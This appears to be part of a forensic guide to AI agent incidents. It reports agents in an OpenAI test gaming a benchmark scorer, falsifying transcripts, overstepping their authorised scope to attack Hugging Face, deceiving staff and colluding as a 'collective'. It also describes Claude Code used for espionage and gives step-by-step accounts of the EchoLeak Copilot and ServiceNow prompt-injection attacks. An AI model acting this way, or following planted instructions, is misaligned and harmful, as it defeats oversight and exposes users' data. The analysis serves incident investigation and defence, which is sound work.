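The links between writers and readers also made it possible to trace assignments. An agent called PHASEONE[big] had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed work on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. No person had authorised the work, so none of these agents had any authority to pass on, even though the assignments looked like a delegation chain.

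Through this tracing, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. Until their third visit, they had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action happened from the nearest moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a date command. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The method is therefore good enough to follow a project over several days, but often too imprecise to show which of two agents had an idea first.

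### Evidence that the agents were after the scorer

ExploitGym asks an agent to attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. Agents assigned these programs began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They therefore had the answers about two days before they attacked Hugging Face.

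The agents didn't just submit those answers, because they expected to be caught. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method, and the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper. They concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running this check, and a calculated flag would have passed. An analyst who examined only the benchmark's real settings would have found no reason for the agents to investigate the scorer, because their reason came from what they had read and what they inferred from it.

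To find out why individual agents joined the attack, the investigators had a model examine the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. It could give each agent several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
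| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures alone don't show that the scorer mattered more than the solutions. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. The categories also overlap, because a record of another agent's run could reveal both how the scorer worked and how to solve the task.

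The agents' earlier behaviour is more convincing evidence. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate by replacing the target program or tampering with the records or the grading. The search for Hugging Face credentials grew out of this work. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might help run the ExploitGym targets, which would have let the agents substitute easier ones. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

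Many agents had no clear plan. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find something useful in old logs and to help other agents. It is reasonable to call the scorer the leading motive, but it did not motivate all 700 or so attackers, and the 60 per cent figure is only a rough estimate.

The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing a task to run an experiment for the group. Their reasoning described this as helping "peers" or the "collective". Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent and to collaborate more with other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents may have been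 applying a trained habit in a setting where nobody wanted it. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar, but the investigators could not pursue it because the effects of training were outside their scope.

### Whether the agents knew they had exceeded their task

The evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

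That finding rests partly on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts from the early set that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. It shows that agents often recognised the limit, but gives no reliable figure for how many did. For the agents quoted, though, it largely rules out lost instructions as the cause of their behaviour.

Some agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the malicious dataset used in the attack.

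In these exchanges, the agents treated the board as if it could grant permission. One checked whether other agents had placed a hold on some cloud credentials, found none and concluded that it could try them. In an incident report, this belongs under authority as well as motive, because the agents it consulted had no right to approve the access.

Such hesitation rarely limited the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases of an agent considering telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did so. One noted that there was no user to notify. Others thought reporting wasn't their task or raised the matter on the board.

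The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people, though their actions sometimes suggest deception. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it a temporary network diagnostic. That label could easily have misled an employee who saw it, whether or not the agent had written that it intended to mislead anyone.

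### What falsified transcripts mean for the evidence

Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to help fool the imagined grader, so they do little to undermine the overall account. However, 7 per cent is probably an underestimate, because the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

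An analyst therefore has to check important tool calls against records the agent couldn't alter. Hugging Face's server logs could be used to check actions against its systems, but actions that never left the sandbox may have no second record unless someone was monitoring the agent from outside, as AgentSpy does.

Analysts usually trust recorded actions more than written reasoning, but here some recorded actions were false, and a search found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. Their reasoning sometimes revealed that a falsification had worked. Investigators can't count on this happening again, because the agents seem to have thought the grader would read their actions but not their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read both might write differently.

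The investigators had to treat the message board with similar caution. Agents tried to delete or edit messages, though the investigators saw no attempt succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to the systems that ran it. Tampering is unlikely because the agents had little reason to delete the messages, but an earlier copy would have been better evidence.

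### Using a model from the incident to read the evidence

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though it was one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or evading security checks. In each transcript section, Sol listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, searched further where necessary and wrote up the results. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

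As at Hugging Face, safety filters initially interfered with the work, until OpenAI gave the investigators access to Sol without its cybersecurity filters.

Sol made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and, in another case, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its description of the malicious change labelled as a diagnostic did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk said the analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

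This bias could have affected the findings on motive, because a reader that accepts an agent's explanation too readily will find more altruism and less deception than a sceptical one. The bias is less likely to have produced the main finding, because an intention to trick a scorer reflects badly on the agents, and their possession of the flags is independent evidence for that finding.

Some results also depended on how the investigators worded a search. In one search, they found that at least 20 per cent of agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50 per cent.

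Sol might also have lied. The investigators saw no specific instance, but they don't claim they would have caught one. Their manual checks could cover only part of the work, since Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and the underlying messages were hard to interpret.

Still, Wijk and colleagues are probably right that nobody could have done the work without AI in the time available. A sensible improvement would be to have a model from another developer read the transcripts too, and to have people check the claims that matter most. For example, a person could have taken 20 of the 100 tagged agents, read the part of each transcript where the agent joined the attack, and compared their own judgements with Sol's tags. This would have given some idea of how reliable the 60 per cent figure was, without anyone having to read a full transcript.

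### The terms of access and the case for independence

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package repository on 6 July. Even within the main period, container resets and truncated files had removed records of some activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They don't know why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Had those runs continued, they might have shown how the agents would use what they had found.

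OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private report, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators say that any other omission important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

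METR and Redwood Research also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms of the inquiry and restricting it to the week of the attack. The inquiry formally covered a longer period, but the criticism fairly describes the evidence. In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, complains that companies can run swarms of agents without oversight or licensing. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, wants companies to be required to report such incidents.

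Despite these restrictions, the outside report was far more revealing than OpenAI's own, according to the blogger thezvi (2026), who complains in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered. The comparison is fair on motive, but OpenAI's report covers a longer period and gives more detail about the company's response.

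METR had called for a broader kind of inquiry in late July, before it agreed the terms of this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. These should establish what the agents did and why, and then trace the behaviour back to its causes in training. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It might well conduct some of these investigations itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the August inquiry shows why the access it requested would matter:

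| Access METR wanted | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model |
| Complete transcripts or the original test environments | Nearly complete transcripts from agents on the board, 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because causes in training were out of scope |
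| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that it also sees value in quicker, narrower investigations, like the August report, to establish the basic facts. The August report does not determine whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that no grader would read their transcripts. Investigators could test this by running the unreleased model on the same tasks with and without that information. However, OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it, which is sensible containment but prevents the experiment for now.

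## A human attacker behind the agent: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that people were directing agents to break into organisations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, came up with the idea themselves. Anthropic attributes the campaign it found to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and outsiders have had little chance to check its claims.

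The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

### Who decided and who did the work

The operators connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol. They also built a software framework that divided each attack into tasks, gave these to several instances of Claude and kept track of the results. Anthropic describes the division of work roughly as follows:

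| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws and prepared an attack | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through a network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
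| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time in these examples was 1 to 14 per cent.

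The overall estimate is less precise than it sounds. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't define "tactical work". Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed any hours the operators worked without Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thinks the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

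The estimate also measures labour, not control. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". His description fits the evidence better, since a person chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. For an analyst assigning responsibility, an operator's approval to use a stolen password matters more than Claude's work in finding it, even though the approval took minutes and the search took hours.

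### What Anthropic could see and a victim could not

A security team at a victim organisation would have had records of what the intruder did on the organisation's systems, such as scans, logins and database queries. The speed of these actions might have suggested automation, but the team could not normally have told from its logs that a language model was choosing the commands, or that the same people were attacking other organisations. Anthropic had records of the attackers' use of its model, Claude.

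| What an analyst would want to know | A victim's evidence | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who was acting | Stolen or newly created accounts, and network addresses | The Claude accounts and their activity over many sessions |
| What the agent's instructions were | Normally none | The operators' requests, including the purpose they gave |
| When people intervened | Normally none | Reviews and approvals between stages |
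| How many organisations were affected | Only itself | About 30 targets, as far as the group used Claude |
| Whether an attack worked | Its own server and account records | Tool results and Claude's own claims |

The last row is a weak point for the provider. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and any investigator reading the transcripts later would also have to check them, preferably against the victim's logs. Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions.

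The request rate is firmer evidence. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, with several operations a second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. Claude also received much more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes to mean that it was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a human reader. But the rate can't show who chose each step, because the framework, which was conventional software, controlled when the operation moved from one stage to the next. An authorised automated security test could also produce a similar rate.

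Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut off the group's access to Claude, but they did not cancel stolen passwords or remove accounts the intruders had created on victims' systems. Only the victims could do that, and some may not have known to look without Anthropic's warning.

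### Inferring the operators' purpose from the sequence

The attackers asked Claude to scan for exposed services, check whether passwords worked and see what data it could reach, which is also what companies hire penetration testers to do. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation. An analyst who saw only a request to list the services on a server could not have told a tester from a spy, because a single request can't establish whether the server's owner has agreed.

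The sequence is much harder to explain as testing. In Anthropic's database example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created an account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. A tester might do some of this to demonstrate a weakness, but would have little reason to rank a client's information by its value to a spy or pass lasting access to another team. The group was also targeting many organisations in several countries at once. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection.

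An analyst could apply the same reasoning to other cases by grouping one operator's sessions, putting them in order and looking for steps that the operator's stated purpose doesn't explain. Before concluding that the operator is malicious, the analyst should check whether those steps have an innocent explanation, for instance by asking for the contract or written permission that a real tester would have.

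The operators' choice of targets and their approvals are good evidence that they intended to spy, but the agent's conduct needs a separate finding. The operators told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Claude carried out harmful actions on systems whose owners had not agreed to them, but that does not show that it shared the operators' aim. Anthropic says Claude worked without access to the wider malicious context. This may be true of many of the tasks, but sorting a company's data by intelligence value is an odd request in a defensive test. Anthropic has not published transcripts that would let others judge how much evidence of the malicious purpose Claude had, and it has an interest in a favourable reading of its model's behaviour.

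The case also shows a limit of comparing an agent's actions with its approved purpose. In the Halden example, the standard came from the manufacturer's policies. Here the attackers configured the agent, so the whole operation would have matched a profile based on their instructions. The analyst needs a standard the operator doesn't control, such as the provider's usage policy or what the target system's owner has permitted.

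### The evidence for Chinese state involvement

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for attributing the campaign to China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what he would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The usage logs also showed that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped during a Chinese holiday.

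Office hours suggest that the operators had regular jobs and indicate where they might live. But many private employees keep the same hours, and a careful group could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine it. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a prominent American model when they could use a private one with less risk of detection, and suggested that they may have wanted Washington to notice. Later cases make her suggestion less persuasive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further operations on Claude to actors that the company links to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. If those attributions are right, such groups use American models often enough that the choice needs no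 special explanation, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

### Criticism of the published evidence

The 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file names. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that good incident reports usually include them so that other defenders can look for the same attack. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it offered no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools could detect.

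Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the output was. Her questions are closer to what was new about the case than requests for indicators of compromise, which could help confirm that an intrusion happened but would not show that a model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. To check that figure, an outsider would need prompts, logs or at least a description of how Anthropic measured it.

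Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the public. The sharing would have helped those organisations, but a victim outside the group, whom Anthropic might not have identified, had no indicators to search for. Anthropic also did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to a copy of the news site's article in the AI Incident Database.

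Some critics suspected the report was marketing, and Anthropic does use it to recommend AI for defence, including in SOCs. However, admitting that spies had used its product was also embarrassing, and the report describes Claude's fabrications. The more serious problem is that readers have to take the report's central numbers on trust.

Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for several cases. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, but notes that it gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects.

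### Linking sessions and accounts in 2026

Anthropic's researchers also tried to work out what set GTG-1002 apart from other attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each actor a risk score out of 100.

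GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median was 16, but several low-risk actors had used more than 30. Across all actors, the correlation between the range of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it had an agent chain the techniques together, and that ATT&CK has no category for this. The score isn't an independent measure of the danger of such chaining, because it includes the actor's threat profile and the observed or potential impact. A suspected state group that had breached government systems would score highly even without an agent. But the comparison shows that an alert based on the number of techniques would have missed what was unusual about the campaign.

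Anthropic is therefore developing signals to detect long chains of autonomous actions and cases where the model decides where to go next inside a network. It also uses a verification programme for some of the riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. The programme could confirm whether a tester has permission before the work starts.

The September 2026 report shows how much investigators can learn from related sessions. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic describes as individually mundane. But in a separate task he had used Claude to write briefings for his director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, so an analyst who reads them hardly has to infer his purpose. In another case, Anthropic connected 16 single-user organisations on its platform to one Iranian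 actor. The actor's projects included pieces that looked like ordinary web development until investigators put them together.

Linking accounts can also make a conclusion more cautious. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian group developing software for a military drone swarm, and found that eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Partly because of this mix, it judged that the group was a small team of freelancers and not a state body. An analyst who treated every linked account as part of the weapons project would have greatly overstated the project's size.

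The person using an account is not always its owner. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would at first appear to show the victim making the attacker's requests. A company that uses Claude may therefore find that someone else's investigation centres on its account, and would need records of its agents' normal activity to show which requests were not its own.

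One account can also carry traffic from several organisations. In a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, some accounts also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute such networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This should be more effective if the attribution is right, but a mistake would affect many more users.

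This evidence can also come from sources other than the provider. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts, victims' source code and the operators' logs. The logs recorded the attackers' use of both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, which neither provider could have seen in full from its own records.

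## Planted instructions and borrowed authority: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow

GTG-1002's operators ran their own agent and wrote its instructions. An attacker can also misuse the victim's agent by leaving text where the agent will read it. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software for handling IT requests and other company work. Microsoft knows of no real attack through the Copilot flaw, and the researcher who reported the ServiceNow problem describes only his own tests. In February 2026, however, someone tampered with Cline, a coding tool, using a stolen credential that they had probably obtained by planting instructions for Cline's own agent.

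### How an email could take data out of Copilot

Aim Security found the Copilot flaw, named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Only a company's own employees could query its Copilot, but Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how an outsider could influence the answers by sending an employee one email.

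When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites, and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. The attacker wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as staff leave, so that Copilot might retrieve part of it for many different questions. The attacker also addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got the email past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. The email could then sit in the mailbox until the employee asked about one of its subjects.

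At that point, the model had the outsider's text and the company's private material in the same prompt. The text contained instructions to take the most sensitive information available and put it in the web address of an image. Copilot's filter normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch an outside address. The attacker's server received the address with the data inside it. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

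Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to open files for it. The employee had the right to read those files, and Copilot could read them because it was working for her, but the email's sender had no such right. Willison (2025), commenting on the research, says the danger arises whenever one system combines private data, malicious text and a way to send data out.

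Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the company made the first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but there is no known victim, so the description is accurate only in that the researchers attacked a commercial product.

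*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores estimate how serious an attack could be, so they don't measure actual harm either.

### What a customer's logs would show

A customer that wanted to check Microsoft's assurance for itself would have had to look for signs of an attack in its own records. In a successful attack, the five planes would probably have contained this:

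| Plane | What an analyst could find | What would be missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The attacker's email and the employee's question | Which passage the model followed |
| Tool calls | Copilot's retrieval of emails and files | Any call to send data, because the browser made the request |
| Identity | A normal session under the employee's account | The attacker, who never signed in |
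| Data | The names and sensitivity labels of the items Copilot read | Which details went into the image address, unless the answer survives |
| Infrastructure | A browser request to a Microsoft Teams address | The onward request from Microsoft's server to the attacker's |

The tool-call row could mislead an analyst most easily. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so an analyst searching for an outgoing message would find none and might conclude that no data had left, even though it left when the browser displayed the answer.

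Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the resources it accessed for each request. A field called XPIADetected shows whether Microsoft's software detected planted instructions in a resource. A true value would be a very useful lead, but the field might well have been false for EchoLeak, which worked by evading this kind of detection. The records omit the full text of questions and answers. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's guide to investigating AI incidents directs analysts to two other products for that text, Purview eDiscovery and DSPM for AI.

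The list of resources has not always been complete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts that in July 2025 a researcher noticed Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without recording in the audit log that it had opened the file. Microsoft reportedly fixed this on 17 August but decided not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. If the fault already existed that spring, a company checking its logs for signs of EchoLeak could have missed some of the files Copilot had read.

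Sometimes even the infrastructure plane would contain no evidence of an attack. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used hidden text in an email to make the agent search a user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own machines might have no trace of it. An analyst investigating such a case would need the provider's records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a campaign against real users.

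Similar flaws have continued to appear. In March 2026, STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) listed CVE-2026-26133, another Copilot flaw that let an attacker extract information with planted commands. It required some action by the user, and nobody was known to have exploited it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a later demonstration by the security company Check Point, in which ChatGPT passed one user's email to another account through a shared internal Artifactory server. The data did not have to travel directly to an attacker's website. OpenAI's test agents had used Artifactory as a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has closed the route that Check Point found.

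### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

The ServiceNow attack starts inside the organisation, from an account with few privileges, whereas EchoLeak needed only an outsider with an email address. Aaron Costello published the attack in November 2025, when he was head of security research at AppOmni, a company that protects online business software.

Three default settings let Now Assist agents pass work to one another. The language model behind them supports "discovery", the ability to find another agent that can help. Agents that a company publishes to the same channel, such as a chat window, automatically join one team. Publishing an agent also lets the rest of its team discover it. When a task needs a different agent, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable one. Costello says most users, and even administrators, don't know the Orchestrator exists.

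For his test, Costello put several agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents read and categorised incident tickets, and another could read, create and update records. He also created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into it before finishing its task, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this alone.

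The administrator then gave the categorising agent a task that involved reading the new ticket. That agent couldn't copy records, so the system brought in the record-management agent, which read the confidential ticket and pasted its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the low-privileged attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records outside the organisation.

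The attack worked because Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the session, unless a company configures them differently. This rule is usually sensible, since an agent can't open the confidential ticket for the low-privileged user if he doesn't have access to it. The rule fails when one person starts a session and the agent follows instructions that another person wrote, because the system checks only the privileges of the person who started it.

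According to AppOmni, ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed that there was no software bug and told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was "expected" under certain default configuration options. Grouping agents by default without the administrator noticing is a poor choice when some of those agents can change records, even though ServiceNow can fairly argue that customers control all of these settings. A customer who never reads the documentation will remain exposed.

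Costello advises companies to put agents with different jobs in separate teams, and to use supervised mode for powerful tools so that a person approves each action. Separate teams limit the damage because the categorising agent can't recruit an agent outside its team. How well supervision works depends on how much the approval request shows. An administrator who has just asked for help with a ticket might easily approve a request to "update" it if the request did not include the new text. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for Now Assist, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but companies can make both changes without it.

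### The delegation chain in the ServiceNow test

In the diagram, ticket A is the confidential one and ticket B contains the planted text.

```
Administrator
   |
   |  starts a task that involves ticket B
   |  (human decision)
   v
Categorising agent, with the administrator's privileges
   |
   |  reads ticket B and follows the planted text
   |  *** purpose changes: no human decision ***
   v
Orchestrator
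   |
   |  selects a helper from the same team
   |  *** power to edit records added: no human decision ***
   v
Record-management agent, with the administrator's privileges
   |
   |  copies ticket A into ticket B
   v
Low-privileged user opens ticket B
```

Both agents act with the administrator's privileges, so the credential stays the same throughout. At the first mark, work done with those privileges starts to follow the low-privileged user's text. At the second, an agent that can edit tickets joins a task that began with an agent for reading them. The administrator's only decision, at the top, did not cover either change.

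A log that recorded only the account would show that the administrator updated ticket B. OAuth delegation tokens could add the names of both agents, but would still leave out the low-privileged user because he never delegated anything. He appears only as the author of ticket B. To find him, the analyst has to search the instruction plane for the text that caused the edit and then check who wrote it.

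### Distinguishing planted instructions from a user's request

An analyst can start quickly by checking two fields in Microsoft's audit records. XPIADetected concerns material Copilot read, so an alert there suggests planted text. JailbreakDetected marks an attempt in the user's own message to get around the model's restrictions, so an alert there suggests the user was the source. Neither field is conclusive, because a detector may miss an attack, and a user can misuse an agent with a polite request that contains no jailbreak.

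It is more reliable to start from the harmful action and look for the text that prompted it, which might be in the user's message, the agent's standing instructions or something the agent read. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. In Costello's test, the mismatch is obvious, because categorising one ticket doesn't require copying another. It would be harder to see in EchoLeak, since Copilot is supposed to read widely. The clearest sign there would be an image address containing company data in Copilot's answer.

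Office documents are full of instructions, and a colleague might legitimately write, "Please copy the error details from the linked ticket," so finding instructions in a ticket or email doesn't prove that someone planted them for an agent. The analyst has to ask whether the author was entitled to have the work done and who benefited from it. The low-privileged user received the contents of ticket A without having the right to read it. The administrator, who could already open ticket A, had no obvious reason to copy it into someone else's ticket.

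A dishonest administrator might still plant the text through another account to create an excuse. The ticket's history should show which account wrote the description and when, and sign-in records might connect that account to the administrator's device. Replays like those proposed for the Halden payment could show whether the text caused the copying, but not who wrote it.

The agent's answer is a poor guide to what influenced the agent. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention the email, so an analyst who followed only the sources in Copilot's answer could miss it. The audit log's list of accessed resources is a better place to look.

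### Which identity to contain

In the ServiceNow test, an analyst who followed the usual procedure for a stolen login would probably block the administrator, whose account made the harmful changes. This would stop the current session, but ticket B would still contain its instructions, and another administrator's session could trigger them again. The analyst should save a copy of the ticket and then remove the planted text or move it where agents can't read it.

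| Identity | Part in the attack | Suggested containment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-privileged user | Wrote the planted text and received the data | Suspend the account, then find out who was using it |
| Administrator | Started the session and unknowingly supplied the authority | End the session and keep the account active, unless other evidence shows a compromise |
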